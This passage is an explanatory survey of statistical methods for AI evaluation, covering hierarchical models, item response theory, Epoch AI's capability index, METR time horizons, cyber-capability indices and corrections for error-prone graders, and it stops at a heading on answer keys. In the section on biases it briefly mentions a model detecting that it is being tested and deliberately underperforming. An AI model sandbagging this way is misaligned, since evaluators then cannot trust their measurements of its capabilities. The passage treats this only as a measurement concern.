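Evaluators who use a hierarchical model must also decide what the score should describe. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is the success rate on the whole population of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

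The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often close, but their uncertainties differ. Miller splits the error into randomness in the answers, which affects both estimates, and the choice of questions, which affects only the estimate of generalized accuracy. With the success rates from his worked example, ten answers to each of 100 questions give a standard error of 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 points for generalized accuracy.

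The NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares three ways of calculating intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times and averaging narrows the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a generalized linear mixed model narrows them further but requires more assumptions. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could not use these results to decide which model in such a pair is better at science in general.

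The mixed model also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. On the table task, the models answered the same question more consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, difficulty varied less, and the models more often gave different answers to the same question. Running each question more times would therefore improve precision more on the logic task, while adding questions would help most on the table task.

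The estimated question effects can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

Messing uses the same kind of decomposition to plan evaluations. Leaving out interactions, the variance of an average score is roughly

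σ²_question/N + σ²_setup/S + σ²_residual/(N × S × R)

for N questions, S setups and R runs of each combination. Adding questions does nothing to the middle term. On a safety benchmark with 141 responses to grade, he calculated that using three prompts and three AI graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduce the error by only another 3%.

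The percentages in such a decomposition depend on the scale. In the same safety data, graders' disagreement about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance when Messing modelled probabilities directly, and 87% when he used log-odds. Graders judged 94% of the responses safe, and near 0 or 1 a small difference in probability is a large difference in log-odds. This disagreement was the largest source of variance on both scales, so the ranking of sources is more trustworthy than the percentages.

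### Right once and right every time

Two AI models with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. To pass a family under the strictest rule, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total.

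The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. Under the strict rule, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the strict rule (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weakest model passed 18.6% of families.

If Astra had the same independent 97.8% chance on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. If it always passed some families and always failed the rest, its strict score would equal its single-try score of 97.8%. Its actual strict score is much closer to 97.8% than to 70%, so its errors are concentrated in a few families. Astra behaves roughly as if it were perfect on twelve of thirteen families and wrong about 30% of the time on the other. A hierarchical model can represent this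 pattern through the variance between questions, which a single average omits.

Which figure matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A safeguard that must refuse every dangerous request has to succeed consistently. For a dangerous capability, the chance of succeeding at least once is more informative, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

Kelly and colleagues also filtered the exam's questions, keeping an original question only if at least one of five earlier AI models got it wrong in four attempts. Performance is probably better on everyday easy questions, which aren't selected because a recent model failed them. Results also differed by domain, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers.

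### Where the method reaches its limits

Gaussian random effects imply that extreme questions and setups are very rare. On most GAIA tasks, however, an AI model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary separately for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning level, fitted these data better than the plain version. The plain version gave each task a single effect shared by all the AI models, so it could not represent a task that one model always solves and another never does. The better fit may therefore come from the added flexibility as much as from the shape of the distribution.

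Moderate departures from the assumptions may do little harm. Messing simulated several, including correlated effects and heavy-tailed scores, and his projections of the error under new designs were off by at most 9%. Having few examples of a source of variation was a bigger problem. With only three prompts, for instance, his nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, although a resampling method based on the fitted model corrected this.

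A bias common to every answer in the data is beyond the reach of any such model. Suppose that every run uses a scaffold that changes the log-odds by an unknown amount β. The equation becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = (μ + β) + model effect + domain effect + question effect

The probability of the answers depends only on the sum μ + β. If the sum is 1.39, the data fit equally well with μ = 1.39 and no bias, or with μ = 2.39 and a bias of −1. Adding more questions makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help determine how much of it is μ and how much is β.

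A Bayesian evaluator can put a prior on β, but these data alone will not narrow it. Suppose the evaluator thinks β is probably small, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and has no strong prior view about μ. If the measured success rate is 80%, the 95% interval for the success rate without the bias runs from about 60% to 91%, even with a million questions. This width comes from uncertainty about the scaffold, so narrowing the interval requires other evidence, such as runs in a different scaffold. The hierarchical model could then estimate the scaffold's influence as a setup effect, though any bias that both scaffolds share would remain.

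Comparisons between AI models are more reliable, because a bias that changes every model's log-odds by the same amount cancels in the difference. A bias that affects only some models does not cancel, for instance if only one of them detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

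## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Hierarchical models are easiest to use when every AI model has answered the same questions, which rarely happens over several years. Evaluators drop a benchmark once new models score close to the maximum, and few people run old models on new tests. To compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model, evaluators need a scale that does not depend on which tests each model took. Most attempts to build such a scale borrow from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

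### Ability and difficulty

An item is a single question. In the one-parameter version of the theory, AI model m has an ability C_m and question b has a difficulty D_b. The probability p of a right answer satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = C_m − D_b

A model therefore has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The two-parameter version adds a slope α_b for each question:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

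A question with a steep slope separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it. If the slope is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so their answers provide little evidence about ability.

Evaluators can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate both together from the same table of results, for instance by maximum likelihood. The data determine only relative values. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so evaluators have to choose a zero and a unit.

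Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests. Suppose that model A took only test X and scored 73%, while model B took only test Y and scored 50%. Model L took both, scoring 88% on X and 27% on Y. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the questions within a test have the same difficulty and a slope of 1. On X, the log-odds are 1 for A and 2 for L, so L is one unit better than A. On Y, they are −1 for L and 0 for B, so B is one unit better than L. B is therefore two units better than A despite its lower score, and it would get about 95% on test X.

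This comparison depends entirely on L. If L had seen part of test Y in training and scored 50% on it, B would look no better than L, and its estimated lead over A would halve. One misleading score distorts the comparison less when dozens of models connect the tests.

Once the difficulties and slopes are known, the standard error of a model's ability is roughly

1/√(Σ α_b² p_b(1 − p_b))

where the sum runs over the questions the model answered. For 100 questions with a slope of 1, the standard error is 0.2 if the model has a 50% chance on each and about 1.0 if it has a 99% chance. Questions that a model nearly always gets right are therefore poor evidence of how able it is.

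### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions, and others from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. The team left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure the benchmarks overlapped enough.

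They used average scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. For the same reason, a score on Cybench's 40 hacking tasks counts as much in the fit as a score on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions.

Ho and colleagues fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They then set the zero and the unit of the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For error bars, they moved one model's ability until the overall fit became 5% worse. These bars show how sensitive the fit is to that ability, but they don't give the probability that the range contains the right value.

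The current index is Bayesian and reports 90% intervals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model in which scores vary around their predicted values according to a beta distribution. Each benchmark has its own slope and noise level, both estimated with partial pooling. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

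A benchmark's slope strongly affects how much a model must improve to raise its score. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points on the scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 90% interval for the score of OpenAI's o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, which is about two and a half months of progress at the faster rate.

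### Checking the index

Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and used it to predict the logarithm of this task length for the rest. The predictions explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA-Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

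This is encouraging, but any two measures that rise steadily over time will be strongly correlated. Predicting which of several models released in the same month has the longest METR horizon would be a harder test.

The overall trend does not seem to depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some at random, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units on their original scale, compared with 0.55 when they kept them all. They also checked for signs that companies had trained models to do well on particular benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on others, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so this is weak evidence of such training. The comparison also would not detect training that raised scores on both groups.

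The units are harder to defend. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. The size of a unit depends on the shape of the curve in the formula, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The choice of curve hardly affects rankings, but it may affect claims about the speed of progress.

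In November 2026, after more than two months of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported on how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

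Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's, using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a profile of the organisation, explains that the internal and public data overlap too little for scores on the two indexes to be compared. Changes in the pace of progress are also hard to detect. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration.

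### METR's time horizon

An index value of 147 means little by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a scale that is easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the calculation. The probability p that an AI model completes a task that takes people time t satisfies

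log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β its slope. This resembles the two-parameter formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR takes the difficulties from people instead of estimating them from the AI models' results, so it can calculate each model's horizon separately. The slope belongs to the AI model here, not to the task.

The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families. METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, giving tasks from large families less weight. To compute the interval, it resamples families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task, and repeats the calculation each time.

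METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because too few of METR's tasks were too hard for the model. None of the tasks takes people more than about 30 hours, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) counts only 31 that take 8 hours or longer.

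METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the formula predicts these success rates for three possible horizons:

| 50% horizon | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 72% | 43% | 25% |
| 12 hours | 82% | 56% | 37% |
| 66 hours | 93% | 78% | 62% |

Even if the 31 long tasks were independent, the success rate on them would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval would extend about 18 points either way. Raising the horizon from 12 hours to 66 increases the expected success rate on 8-hour tasks by only 22 points. Results on the more plentiful one-hour tasks can't determine the horizon either, because METR also estimates the curve's slope from the data. A flat curve and a steep one can match on short tasks but reach 50% at very different task lengths.

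With so few hard tasks, each one can change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for the previous model, Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

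The upper limit matters most for safety. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some level, which requires an upper bound on what the model can do. A test that the model has nearly mastered can only give a lower bound. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

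### What the time horizon assumes

The interval of 5 to 66 hours reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but assumes that the formula is correct. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Under a steep curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures in the data lead to a flatter fitted curve, which drops to 50% at a longer task length.

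METR compared several alternatives by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the calculation. The version that predicted best used one slope for all AI models and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Using only METR's private tasks gave about 7 hours. Both figures are within the published interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

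The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For some tasks it has no successful human attempt and relies on a researcher's estimate, which is typically less accurate. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction reduced the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR warns that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

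The time a task takes people, even if measured perfectly, is an imperfect measure of how difficult the task is for an AI model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data with a separate difficulty for each task, as item response theory would. It concludes that ignoring the variation in difficulty between tasks of similar length makes METR's 80% horizons far too long, but changes forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon by no more than about a year.

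A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite, which consists of self-contained, automatically marked tasks. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was marked automatically. Drawing on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real research work are shorter and have grown more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

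### Whether one ability explains the scores

Both scales give each AI model a single ability. Factor analysis is the usual way to check such an assumption. It looks for a few unobserved quantities that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. With two factors, F and G,

score of model m on benchmark b = a_b F_m + c_b G_m + remainder

where a_b and c_b describe how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor. If one factor were enough, the second term would add nothing, and what was left over on one benchmark would be unrelated to what was left over on another.

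Ho and colleagues cite Burnham's principal components analysis of nearly the same data, which uses a method closely related to theirs. Two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly the general ability in the index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Anthropic's models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken.

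A large first component is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks, because general progress over time can also produce one. Suppose that coding and vision scores are unrelated among AI models of the same generation, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 within a generation. If general progress raises both scores together, adding shared variation with a standard deviation of 3 across the whole dataset, their correlation will be 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. An analysis of models from many years would then find one dominant factor, even though a current model's coding score would not help predict how its vision compares with that of its rivals.

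*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the related objection that factor models do not separate an AI model's size from its capability. It proposes a method that includes both size and measurement error, and reports better results than either factor models or formulas based on size alone. Another option is to estimate several abilities for each AI model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so people and AI models cannot share a single ranking of difficulty. However, every extra ability has to be estimated from the same incomplete table of scores, so each estimate becomes less certain.

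Factors only show which scores are correlated. To find out whether a test measures the property it is named after, psychologists also check its convergent and discriminant validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) defines convergent validity as a test's correlation with other measures of the same construct. A test has discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from measures of different constructs.

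METR's horizons are based mainly on software tasks, yet GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, predicted them well. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software tasks, predicted them worse than guessing the average would have. Ho and colleagues had few models with scores on both tests, and a different sample might reverse the result. Still, GPQA-Diamond's result suggests that much of the agreement between AI benchmarks comes from general progress. If so, a high correlation between two hacking tests would not prove that they measure hacking.

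A better check would measure at least two properties, each in at least two ways, on AI models of similar general ability. For example, it could test hacking and biology, each with multiple-choice questions and with practical tasks. The two hacking tests should agree more closely than the two multiple-choice tests do. If the multiple-choice tests agree more closely, the test format is affecting the scores more than the skill is.

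### Dangerous skills behind a general score

A single ability is a reasonable summary for tracking overall progress, but it is much less suitable for judging whether an AI model has one particular dangerous skill. Suppose a model has scores on 20 benchmarks with similar slopes, and only one of them tests hacking. If its hacking improves by the equivalent of 20 index points and nothing else changes, its general index rises by roughly one point, which is less than the width of o1's interval. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field.

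For hacking, the problem is worse than this example suggests, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from that domain's benchmarks. For cybersecurity, it first added 34 benchmarks and recalculated everything.

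The cyber index showed a jump that a general score could have hidden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI scales all these indices to rise at the same long-run rate as the general index, so they can show that a model is unusually good at something for its time, but not that a whole domain is advancing faster than others. AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks do not have this limitation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months.

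Even a cyber index averages over different skills. Most of the benchmarks behind the figure for Mythos Preview test whether an AI model can exploit a known weakness in software. Finding unknown weaknesses is a separate skill, and the best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for it that Epoch AI knew of. Epoch AI therefore looked at other evidence, which was mixed. Organisations reported a much larger number of serious vulnerabilities after gaining access to the model, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

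## Correcting for graders and answer keys that make mistakes

Standard errors, hierarchical models and capability scales all assume that every answer was marked correctly. But the grader is a person, another language model, or a program that compares the answer with a key, and all three make mistakes. The resulting error is systematic, so a larger benchmark does not remove it.

### False alarms and missed cases

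Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 of a chatbot's conversations and flags the harmful ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. If θ is the true rate of harm, the grader will on average report

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the share of conversations flagged correctly, and the second is the share flagged by mistake. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, a chatbot that never does harm would appear harmful in 2% of conversations. A chatbot that does harm in half of its conversations would appear harmful in only 46% of them, because missed cases outnumber false alarms.

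Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ̂ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using this correction for language models that grade other models. If the grader in the example flags 3% of conversations, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%, which means roughly 200 of the grader's 300 flags are false alarms.

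The estimate is negative when the observed rate is below 2%. For instance, an observed rate of 1.5% gives −0.6%. This can happen by chance or because the evaluators have underestimated the specificity. They usually report zero in such cases, which does not mean that the chatbot is harmless.

When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 0.99, the rate would be 2.2%. Evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates from conversations that people have labelled, and this adds to the uncertainty:

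variance of θ̂ ≈ [Var(observed rate) + (1 − θ)² Var(specificity) + θ² Var(sensitivity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

If the evaluators knew both error rates exactly, the 95% interval would run from 0.8% to 1.5%. If they estimated the specificity from 200 harmless conversations and the sensitivity from 50 harmful ones, it would run from −1.1% to 3.4%. With 2,000 harmless conversations, it would run from 0.3% to 1.9%. Labelling more harmful conversations would barely change the interval, because θ² is tiny.

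Small calibration sets are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers as similar or not. In the calibration set, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%. To include this uncertainty in its intervals, the study redraws GPT-5.4's error rates in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one set of film recommendations was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

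The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial AI agent in which the automatic grader found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can only rescale the grader's flags, so it estimated a defect rate of zero or less.

### Combining machine grades with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels differently. The machine grades n items, and both the machine and people grade another m items drawn at random from the same source. The estimate is

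θ̂ = average machine grade on the n items − average of (machine grade − human label) on the m items

The second average measures how far the machine's grades are too high or too low, without a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. If p is the rate the machine reports and d is the share of items on which machine and people disagree, then

variance of θ̂ = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

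Machine grades are cheap, so evaluators can collect enough of them to make the first term very small. The second term depends on the number of human labels and how often the machine is wrong.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the machine:

θ̂ = average human label on the m items + λ × (average machine grade on the n items − average machine grade on the m items)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the machine's grades track the human labels. The table shows the results of the variance formulas for 10,000 machine grades and 250 human labels, first for the grader in the example and then for one that marks exam answers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90.

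| Method | Standard error when 1.1% of conversations are harmful | Standard error when 60% of exam answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| PPI | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |

For the exam, all three corrections improve on using the human labels alone. For rare harm, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than the human labels alone, because the machine grader's false alarms outnumber the real cases. The figure for PPI++ is also optimistic, since 250 random conversations would include only about three harmful ones, too few to choose λ well.

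Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen when both use the same random labels. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which answer people had preferred in three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and a rival. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as known, estimated Claude's win rate from those votes and the GPT models' predictions, and repeated this 1,000 times.

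Without correction, the nominal 90% intervals in some match-ups never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals all contained it about 90% of the time or more, but they differed greatly in width. Rogan–Gladen's intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they gave almost no information. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++'s were 27 to 30.

Yet the known votes, between 41 and 49 per match-up, would alone have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The corrections made the machine grades safe to use, but the grades were too inaccurate to add anything. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where random guessing gives 1. Better graders would help more, though there may be a limit when the model under test is as capable as the grader. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, in that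 case, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Graders that treat models differently

If a grader's error rates are the same for every AI model, evaluators using Rogan–Gladen can measure them once and reuse them, whereas PPI needs new human labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested reusing error rates on two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from the MMLU-Pro exam.

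In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, moved the estimate further from the true difference, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points also excluded the true difference.

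For Gemma's biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09. Rogan–Gladen divides by this quantity, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting it for each model, and the difference between models. This check would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and the grader seemed to treat them similarly, but Rogan–Gladen still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Evaluators who grade a new model's transcripts should therefore label some of them, even if the grader did well on the model's predecessor.

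### Several graders and no trusted labels

Sometimes evaluators have several graders but no trusted labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates each grader's error rates using only how the graders agree and disagree. In the model, each item has a true label that nobody observes, and each grader has its own sensitivity and specificity. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that among items with the same true label, one grader's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

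A program can fit the model by first treating the majority vote as correct and calculating each grader's error rates against it. It then applies Bayes' rule to each item. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. The program recalculates the error rates from the resulting probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

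Estimating graders' error rates from their yes-or-no votes alone generally takes at least three graders. Three graders' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to determine three sensitivities, three specificities and the overall rate of harm, if the evaluators also assume that the graders do better than chance.

Suppose 10% of items are harmful and three graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. If their errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 9, so three flags raise the odds from 1/9 to 81, a probability of 98.8%. But if the graders always make the same mistakes, the second and third flags add no information, and the correct probability is 50%. Fitting a model that assumes independent errors to their votes makes the estimate even less accurate. Graders that never disagree appear to be perfect,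 so the estimated probability rises to 100%, and an independent fourth grader that correctly disagreed with them would appear to be inaccurate.

Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent graders were predicted to be right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and a method that weights graders by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and divided the human annotators, so some of the models' "errors" are differences of opinion, but they still count as errors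 for a grader meant to stand in for people.

Disagreement among graders is an unreliable warning of error because graders can make the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the errors that graders shared.

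A second grader can still be useful. On three of the four benchmarks in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), two graders with 30 items gave more reliable scores than one grader with any number of items. Reliability here means consistency across a pool of nine AI graders, so a bias shared by all nine would not lower it.

### How many people should rate each item

All these corrections need a source of truth, usually human judgement, but people disagree too. If 60% of people would call a reply harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it harmless 35% of the time. With 11 raters, this still happens 25% of the time.

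In *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examined how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator from five real sets of ratings, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They used it to generate ratings for two AI models, one of them worse by a controlled amount, and checked which of thousands of budgets and divisions would reliably detect the difference.

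The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results that reflected the range of opinion generally required more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well, but the best division depended on the score. Many items with a few raters each worked best for measuring agreement with the majority verdict, since extra raters seldom change the majority. Fewer items with many more raters each worked better for scores that compare the whole spread of opinion, and so distinguish a reply that 6 in 10 people find harmful from one that 9 in 10 do.

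*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile within a fixed budget. Raters have habits, such as general leniency, that affect every item they rate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits and found that significant results required larger budgets.

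### Wrong answers in the key

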